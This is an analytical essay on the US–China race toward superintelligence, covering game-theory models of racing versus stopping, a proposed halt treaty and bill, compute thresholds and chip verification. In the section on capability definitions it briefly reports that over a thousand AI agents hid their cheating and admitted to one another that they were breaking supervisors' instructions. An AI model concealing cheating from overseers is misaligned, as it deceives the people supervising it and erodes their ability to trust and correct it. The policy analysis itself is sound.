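The case for racing is that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military and economic lead, the country that comes second may never recover. President Trump put it as "whoever wins AI, wins" in September, Common Dreams reported. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that such a lead would make any arms control deal unstable, because each side would have so much to gain by breaking out of it. Hunter Ash, who rejects most AI safety arguments, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons in a post quoted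 in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, so each side can deter the other, but Ash argues that building superintelligence and using it are the same act. If America stopped and China secretly built a superintelligence that obeyed Chinese orders, America would have nothing to retaliate with.

The case for stopping together rests on the danger behind Mark Beall's second race. A superintelligence that escaped its makers would harm both countries, so the winner would gain nothing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the United States could also lose a race it had provoked, or start a war that might turn nuclear.

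Both arguments are sound if their premises are true. People who accept one and reject the other mostly disagree about how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI, and how bad that would be compared with winning.

### A game with two countries

A simple game from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the disagreement precise. The United States and China each choose to race or to stop. If both stop, nothing changes and each scores 0. If one country builds a superintelligence that it can control, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If the builder loses control, both lose 90. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The numbers are illustrative, and only their proportions matter.

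The table gives one country's average score at two levels of risk that the builder loses control. For example, a country that races alone at a 2% risk scores 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8.

| What the countries do | Score at 2% risk | Score at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the other stops | 8 | −10 |
| It stops, the other races | −11.6 | −26 |
| Both race | −1.8 | −18 |

At a 2% risk, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing scores 8 rather than 0 if the other stops, and −1.8 rather than −11.6 if the other races. So both race and score −1.8, though both would have preferred to stop together and score 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, a bare promise to stop gives little assurance, because each country would gain by breaking it.

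At a 20% risk, a country whose rival stops should stop too, because stopping yields 0 and racing yields −10. If the rival races, racing is still the less bad choice, at −18 against −26 for stopping. The game has become a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and otherwise settle for smaller game. Two countries that fear this risk will therefore stop if they trust each other and race if they don't.

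The game changes when racing alone is no longer worthwhile. If p is the risk, W the value of winning and D the size of the catastrophe, this happens at p = W/(W + D), which is 10% with these numbers. Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the risk of doom was "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50% only for someone who thinks losing control would be just as bad as winning would be good. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. But one reader of the essay pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold.

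*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, found a similar switch. In its game, each country chooses between careful and accelerated development. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a chance x of coming first, and if either country accelerates, both lose c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt when it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.1, it is a stag hunt only if c exceeds 3.2. Somebody always builds the technology in this game, so it describes an agreement on safety standards better than a halt.

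A model of the AI race easily produces a prisoner's dilemma if it leaves out catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) scores each country by its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety does not count toward the score, so a country that slows down for safety loses by definition. Some officials may really think this way, but the model assumes that racing is rational instead of showing it.

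The opposite result can also depend on the numbers an author picks. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dangers of racing make the race a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) agree in *Against racing to AGI*. They score mutual restraint at 5 and racing alone at 3, having raised the first score from 3 because they expect cooperation to reduce risks, including war. That expectation may well be right, but it is a judgement about the world and can't be tested with a game-theory model.

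### Does greater danger make countries stop?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater danger does not deter countries once a race is under way. The table shows why. If the other country is racing at a 20% risk, a country faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it races or not. It scores −18 if it races and −26 if it stops, and that 8-point difference comes entirely from the contest between the two countries. The difference would still be 8 if a catastrophe took away 9,000 points. Tan concludes that even serious accidents would not deter the racers, and recommends making unsafe developers liable and sharing the prize. Sharing also helps in the simple game. If winning added 5 points instead of 10 and losing subtracted 5 instead of 10, the stag hunt would begin at a risk of about 5%.

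Tan's result weakens if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose competition makes both countries cut corners, raising the risk from 20% with one racer to 30% with two. If both race, each scores −27, slightly worse than the −26 for stopping alone, so a country would stop even if the other carried on.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related result for two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable pattern. When it is moderate, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing (keeping level with safety research), as in a stag hunt. When it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, since a firm that paces gives up less growth.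 Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the two countries directly and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, racing is the only stable outcome under its formulas until the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the countries are in a stag hunt, where each does best by doing what the other does. Above that, each would pause whatever the other did. These thresholds are probably too low for a real halt, because a country that pauses in this model can still win the race safely.

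### When governments disagree about the danger

Suppose Washington puts the risk at 20% and Beijing puts it at 2%. Washington would stop if Beijing did, but Beijing prefers to race whatever Washington does. Washington can see this, so it races too, just as it would if it thought the risk was low. To get a halt, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that the risk is above 10% or change what Beijing gains by racing, because more alarm in Washington would not change Beijing's choice.

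The two governments may also value winning differently. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services more than they want to reach human-level AI. If so, they would give up less by halting at the frontier than the game assumes. But, as Aschenbrenner argues, a government that comes to believe superintelligence could destroy the world will probably also come to believe that it could use superintelligence to rule the world. Evidence that makes Beijing more afraid of superintelligence might therefore also make it more eager to build it.

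### How likely does detection have to be?

Inspection can make a deal hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let G be what a country gains by cheating undetected, P what it loses if inspectors catch it, and q the chance that they do. On average, cheating earns (1 − q)G − qP, which is negative when q exceeds G/(G + P). With G = 10 and P = 40, q has to exceed 0.2, so inspectors need to catch only slightly more than one cheat in five. Doubling P to 80 lowers the threshold to one in nine.

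In a stag hunt, a country gains nothing by cheating as long as the other side keeps its word, even without inspectors. Inspection then mainly reassures each country that the other has really stopped. It also has to detect cheating quickly. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. At some levels of danger, firms keep pacing only if that delay is short enough.

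The required q is much higher if a single act of cheating could win everything. If G is 1,000 and P is still 40, q has to exceed 96%. A country that already had a superintelligence under its control might also be beyond punishment, so inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded. If they had a 5% chance of finding it each month, they would catch 46% of projects that took a year. That would be more than enough in the first example but is far below the 96% needed here. Cheating would still carry the risk of losing control of the AI. This should deter a government that believes in the danger, so inspectors have most to fear from a government that doesn't.

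These games leave out much else. A false alarm could end an agreement that everyone was keeping. Companies, armies and voters press governments for different policies, and other countries can join the race. The score of 0 for stopping together also leaves out the medicines and economic growth that better AI might have brought.

### What if America stopped alone?

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months, the time the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up. That estimate depends on the gap between the two countries' models. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. In April 2026, CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model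 only 2.7% ahead in March. The CAISI and Stanford findings could both be accurate, because a small difference in scores may still take months to make up.

Then in July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. The lowest estimate of the US lead is a couple of weeks, from the headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

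Kimi K3 did less well on other tests. The Decoder reports that it trailed American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, though CAISI based its hacking score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The best open models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. The Decoder also cites a British estimate that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI finds that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

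A gap of roughly four to eight months fits most of this evidence, and it seems to be shrinking. Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months is therefore still reasonable, though perhaps slightly high. The comparisons mainly cover released models, so the true gap could be larger if American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. A pause shorter than the gap would reduce the American lead without putting the United States behind. A longer pause would let a Chinese company develop the most advanced models, outside the reach of American safety rules.

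### Would an American pause slow China too?

Casar argues that it would, because Chinese companies train their models on American ones. There is good evidence that they do. Chan told the committee that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all documented large distillation campaigns, and that Anthropic attributed some to DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies also have a strong motive to copy. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. American companies try to stop their models from helping attackers, so a model trained on their outputs would see little hacking to learn from.

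But Chan also testified that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress. Chinese researchers have published real advances, such as DeepSeek's method for processing long texts with less computation and memory. Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad probably helped too.

Timing also weakens Casar's argument. American models already on sale would stay on sale during a pause, so Chinese companies could keep copying them until they caught up. The lack of new models to copy would matter mostly after that, when Chinese companies had to advance the frontier themselves with much less computing power. That could add a useful delay to the first six months, though nobody can say how long. The United States could also get part of this benefit by blocking distillation while its own companies carried on, so Casar's point supports tighter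 limits on access to American models at least as well as it supports a pause.

Guthrie replies that it is naive to limit America and expect China to do the same. That is an objection to Casar's hope that American restraint would bring Beijing to a deal, but not to his argument about distillation, which implies that Chinese companies would slow down whether or not Beijing wanted them to. Guthrie has the stronger position on whether restraint would lead to a deal, unless Beijing already fears the technology and doubts only America's intentions. In both columns of the table, the country that stops alone gets the worst score. Even Dario Amodei, who wants a slowdown, called the possibility that China would not honour one the "toughest aspect of our situation", Common Dreams reports.

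A deal between the two countries would remove that problem, but without global enforcement it might gain only a couple of years, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025. Catching up has since become easier because a third country can download an open model that is only months behind the frontier, though it would still need chips to go further.

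## What exactly would a halt forbid?

Two governments that agreed to a halt would still have to define what their companies must stop doing. Negotiators could set the limit by training compute, which a developer can calculate before a run begins, or by capability, which is what people fear but nobody can measure until the model exists. MIRI's draft relies mainly on compute. The Sanders–Casar bill uses a capability test for its permanent ban and a compute test for its pause.

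### A line drawn in compute

Scher and colleagues sort training runs by size. The last column shows how long it would take to reach each limit with 16 H100s, the largest group of chips anyone could keep outside a monitored site.

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | About 10 weeks |
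| Any other run above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | About a week |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Under a week |

Before starting a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to show officials all the code and data and estimate the total number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

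Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and because they wanted a margin in case training methods improved. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP had so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed that amount by accident.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using all of these models under the halt. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, was stricter on this point because it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

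Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, call the compute thresholds in earlier American and European rules arbitrary because they measure computing power rather than risk. They prefer licences and independent audits that focus on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They are right that nothing special happens at 10²⁴, and a model just below that threshold could be more dangerous than one above it if its developers had better data. But auditors can examine a model only after it has been trained, which is too late if the finished model is itself the disaster one fears. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capability directly, and use compute only as a stand-in.

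### A line drawn in capability

The Sanders–Casar ban on systems that outperform humans in most domains may already cover the leading models of December 2026, depending on which humans one compares them with. These models probably do better than an average adult at most desk tasks that take a person an hour or less, such as translating a letter, solving an equation or writing a short program. But they probably do not beat the best specialists in most fields, especially on projects that take months.

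The choice of tests could also affect which models are banned. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September on an index of AI capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and led in mathematics but not in software engineering. Officials who gave mathematics a lot of weight might ban a model they would have cleared with a different mix of tests.

The other half of the definition is the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. Probably no current model has that ability, but nobody can test for it directly, so officials would have to judge from smaller tests. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence in nearly the same way, but it treats any unauthorised run above the compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not need to prove what the model could do.

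Current systems fit the bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" much better. The list includes the capacity to deceive humans. Axios reports that in the Hugging Face breach, more than a thousand OpenAI agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

The bill's effect on systems with the listed traits is less clear. Casar described the bill as banning them, according to Roll Call. But *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the traits, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary. If Casar is right, some leading models could be illegal as soon as the law took effect. If the traits are only warning signs, the same models would face closer scrutiny.

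The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would make these judgements with advice from a board of scientists. Until it had staff, prosecutors and courts would presumably have to apply the definition in cases where people could go to prison. The problem would be worse in a treaty, because each government would have a reason to find that the other's best model met the definition and its own did not. Governments could also argue about a count of operations, but they would have less room to disagree.

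### How a compute limit ages

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, a run of C operations t years from now would match a run of C × gᵗ operations today. With g = 3, the rate in MIRI's draft, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

Scher and colleagues set the limit with mid-2025 training methods in mind, and it has become looser as methods have improved. If training efficiency has tripled each year since August 2025 (g = 3), a run at the limit in December 2026 can achieve as much as a run of a little over 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could with the older methods. DeepSeek-R1 took about that much compute, and Scher and colleagues had meant to keep new models below that level.

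The true rate is probably higher than 3. That figure comes from work by Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023, mainly on pre-training. Newer estimates vary enormously:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6, with results from 1 to 50, and about 9 for models at the frontier of algorithmic quality.
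- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025, and predicts about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

MIRI published the last of these only five weeks after its draft treaty. The table shows how much the choice of g matters.

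| g | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after three years | Years until a 10²⁴ run is worth a 5 × 10²⁶ run today (the size of Grok 4's) | Years until a 10²² run is worth a 10²⁴ run today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 10²⁷ | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 1.25 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 | 1.2 |

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold each year (g = 10), then within two years anyone with 16 H100s could legally train, in a week, a model that now requires a prohibited run. To prevent that, officials would have to cut the limits tenfold every year, and the limits would soon cover home computers.

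The estimates are so uncertain partly because companies often do not disclose how much compute they use, and partly because developers tune models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure progress. Epoch AI adds that none of the pre-training estimates it reviewed fully captures improvements in post-training.

A halt could itself reduce g. Some of the measured progress comes from distillation, and those gains would run out once laggards caught up with the frontier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past gains to a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. The biggest was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In one comparison, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If future improvements work the same way, developers under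 a cap would miss much of the benefit. Such improvements would also be harder to discover under a cap, because researchers have to test them at many scales, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains.

That is encouraging for supporters of a compute limit, but the evidence is thin because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions about larger runs are extrapolations. Epoch AI also points out that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A cap would most likely slow the improvement of methods without ending it.

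### What a limit on new models misses

A company that could not train a new model might keep training an old one. Grok 4 took 500 times the compute allowed for a new model, so a fairly small addition to it might be enough to advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues therefore set a lower limit for further training of existing models, 10²³ FLOP, which is a five-thousandth of what Grok 4 took. Their definition of training includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. It is less clear whether several runs on the same model, each just under the limit, would count as one. But inspectors would see each run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse to approve it.

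Companies can also get better results from a model without training it further, by using more computing power when they run it. They can let it reason for longer, or have many copies work on one problem. A halt would make this easier by freeing chips that companies now use for training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of progress could undermine an agreement that mainly limits training, but in 2025 they thought their proposed agreement would probably still be enough if governments adopted it soon.

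AI that does AI research is a more serious gap, since it could find better methods that make compute limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their use alone to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Sanders and Casar stated in the announcement of their bill, which Orlando Advocate reprinted, that models could already automate AI research. If they are right, a treaty signed now would need controls on use, which are more invasive and which MIRI hoped to avoid. Inspectors would have to distinguish a model fixing a shop's website from the same model improving a training algorithm.

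The speed of automated research under a compute cap depends on how much progress each increase in research effort brings. If the returns are high enough, each improvement in AI speeds up the next; otherwise, progress slows. Epoch AI finds that existing estimates fall on both sides of the threshold between these outcomes. A cap would help slow the research if automated researchers needed large training runs to make or test their discoveries, but they might find ways to work without such runs.

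### Why MIRI would restrict research

Since better methods weaken any compute limit, Scher and colleagues would also restrict the search for them. Their draft covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or let developers build it with far less compute
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or get around the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
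- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international office with a representative from every member country would classify such work as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could do controlled research under monitoring. Governments would have to stop prohibited research and forbid people from funding, teaching or publishing it. A national agency would punish violations and take reports from scientists who made a restricted discovery by accident.

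Another reason is that a breakthrough might come without warning, whereas officials could foresee steady progress and lower the limits in time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress at once. Someone might also develop a different kind of AI that needs few specialised chips, in which case limits on compute would do little.

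Forbidding scientists to teach or publish their ideas is censorship. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that it is necessary in this case and that the rules should be as narrow as possible. They also cite precedents. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates free speech. In 1975, biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, voluntarily ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

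Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show that governments can adopt such rules, not that the rules will work. The nuclear example is also a weak comparison, because few people outside government programmes ever needed to know how to build a bomb, while nearly five million people have taken one online course in machine learning.

The restrictions would be hard to keep narrow. The draft permits research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities. But Google's researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 in a paper about translating languages. An official reading it then might well have approved it as a specific application.

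On enforcement, Scher and colleagues point out that frontier research depends on few people. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. Most researchers want legal, paid work, so ending funding and publication would stop many of them without arrests. Developers would also struggle to use an illegal discovery in a monitored run, because inspectors would check the code against the list of approved techniques.

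Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative to today's methods without anyone noticing. If AI can do much of the research, a small group could accomplish what now takes a large laboratory, and keeping track of the 5,000 would no longer be enough.

Even an imperfectly enforced ban could delay progress by years. If it cut g from 10 to 2, it would take nine years, instead of less than three, before a 10²⁴ FLOP run could match what a run the size of Grok 4's can achieve today.

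### What would stay legal?

Companies could keep running ChatGPT and other existing services, but only on monitored chips. Researchers could still build specialised systems for drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robotics. Officials could let some projects, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, exceed the 10²⁴ limit under supervision. Roll Call reports that Casar has similarly said the bill would not pause all AI, and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs.

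Safety research would stay legal too, and giving it time is the main purpose of the halt. But some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human preferences, which companies used to make chatbots far more useful. Under MIRI's rules, someone would have to decide whether the next such technique was a safety measure or a prohibited advance.

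A halt would also limit safety researchers to today's models and permitted smaller ones. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear in more advanced systems, which nobody could build during the halt. Researchers would have to solve those problems largely in theory, or ask permission to build the kind of model the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Models that people have already downloaded

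No treaty could recall a model whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using such models and aim only to prevent large modifications. Small changes would be almost impossible to stop. Removing a model's safety training, for example, takes far less than 10²² FLOP, so anyone could do it without approval. The Sanders–Casar bill would have officials supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but they could not destroy copies on computers they did not know about.

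People could also use open models to train smaller ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained from, with 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, a small copy of gpt-oss-120B would take about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve that training run, but the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would not forbid it.

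The best open models trail the frontier by only a few months. So if governments waited another year to sign a treaty, the public would have much stronger models than it has today, however strictly the treaty limited new training.

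## How could countries check that others have stopped?

Scher and colleagues propose five steps for proving to governments that their rivals have halted frontier AI development. The parties would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, gather nearly all AI chips in monitored sites, check what the chips compute, and check that scientists have stopped the forbidden research. Each government would do most of the searching on its own territory. An international technical body would send inspectors, and American and Chinese intelligence agencies would look for anything the governments and inspectors had missed.

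| Step | What the inspectors see | How soon it could be ready | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Owners' declarations, sales records, satellite images, power use | Under a year for a registry and satellite searches | Small or hidden sites |
| Track new chips | Factory output, transfers, signals that reveal a chip's location | 2 to 4 years for location signals | Smuggling and resale |
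| Gather chips in monitored sites | Serial numbers, camera footage, everything that passes the gate | Under a year for inspections, under two for joint control of gates | Many small groups of chips |
| Check what chips compute | Power use, network traffic, samples of the work | 1 to 5 years for chips that reveal tampering | Secret sites, and accounting for every hour of use |
| Check research | Interviews, employment records, informants | Under a year to start tracking experts | Small teams, and AI that does research |

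The time estimates come from Scher and Thiergart, who assume that governments badly want the agreement to work. They first published the estimates in November 2024, so some of the waiting time has already passed.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Under MIRI's draft, governments would have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Officials would check owners' declarations against the sales records of chip and server makers, and could pay people to hand chips over. Scher and colleagues expect to have sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. But they allow two years for the smallest groups, so a country could miss the treaty's 120-day deadline without cheating.

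Sales records can show who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Finding the data centres that house the chips is harder. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres covers about 15% of the chips, though its researchers looked only for the largest sites.

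Foreign governments can search for data centres by satellite without asking permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In a test, one researcher's image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Power records are also less useful for finding small sites. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but a site with 100 H100s draws about as much power as any of the world's millions of mid-sized businesses.

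These figures hold only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government were, outsiders could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail.

How much that matters depends on what a hidden site could do. The times below assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their top speed, as in MIRI's draft.

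| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit | Time to match Grok 4's training | Could satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 160 years | No |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 2 months | Very probably |

A site with 1,000 chips, too small for satellites to find, could break the treaty in under two weeks, but it would need 16 years to match Grok 4 with today's training methods. If those methods became ten times more efficient each year, then after two years the same site could do it in about two months. Inspectors therefore depend as much on the research ban to keep methods from improving as they do on satellites.

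If intelligence pointed to a suspicious building, either government could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft's version is weaker because the United States and China must both approve each inspection, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious but wouldn't prove a violation, since the government might be protecting an unrelated military secret.

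### Tracking new chips

Inspectors could monitor new chips more easily, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip through packaging and testing to a declared site. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

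The records of TSMC and ASML do not show what a Chinese factory makes for Chinese customers, so the United States would need inspectors inside Chinese plants. American export controls give China a reason to build more plants. These are hard to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Counting what a known factory produces would be harder, and it takes long-term access.

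Once a chip is running, officials could check its location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks also cause delays. And if someone extracted the key, a different chip could reply in its place.

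Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would keep their keys safe from a capable government, which is partly why they expected the method to take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think officials could use it against smugglers within about a year. They cite costs of under $1 million for software and at most $12.5 million a year for servers. Both timelines may be right, because a smuggler has far fewer resources than a state. Neither version of the method would work while chips sit in a crate or a warehouse.

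Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a much simpler check. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5% of an owner's chips were missing, a request for 60 of them would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace nearly 0.5% of such chips every year because of faults.

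Site visits are more thorough, but a determined smuggler can still fool the inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identities of the people they meet and test whether the machines work.

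### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. At 2025 prices that sum would buy nearly 150,000 H100 chips, or somewhat fewer if it also had to cover the servers and cables to run them.

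In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Lau and colleagues report that the case went to the Justice Department late that year, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted Commerce. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

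The department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. By then, The New York Times had reported that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the accusation groundless, and no court has ruled on it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

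Huang had said a few weeks earlier that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Either he was right, and the US government spent two years failing to settle a question that Nvidia could answer, or he was wrong, and Nvidia had lost track of its own products. Neither is encouraging for a treaty that gives governments 120 days to locate almost every AI chip in the world.

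But the affair is a somewhat unfair test. American officials were investigating a foreign company in countries where they had no right to enter its buildings. Under a treaty, the host governments would have to let inspectors in, and they would have a stronger motive to cooperate if they believed the chips could help end the world.

Megaspeed's business also shows why knowing a chip's location is not enough. A Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a foreign data centre and train models on them from home, even though every chip was where its owner said it was. Commerce addressed this loophole with an interim rule on 16 November.

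Nvidia has since promised to require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies a chip's identity and location, and to inspect some sites in person. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, or about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips. The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March, and in late November its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill.

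### The limit of 16 chips

Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras on site. Owners of smaller groups of up to about 1,000 chips would have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Anyone could keep chips with the combined computing power of up to 16 H100s at home or in an office. Few people would notice this limit, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

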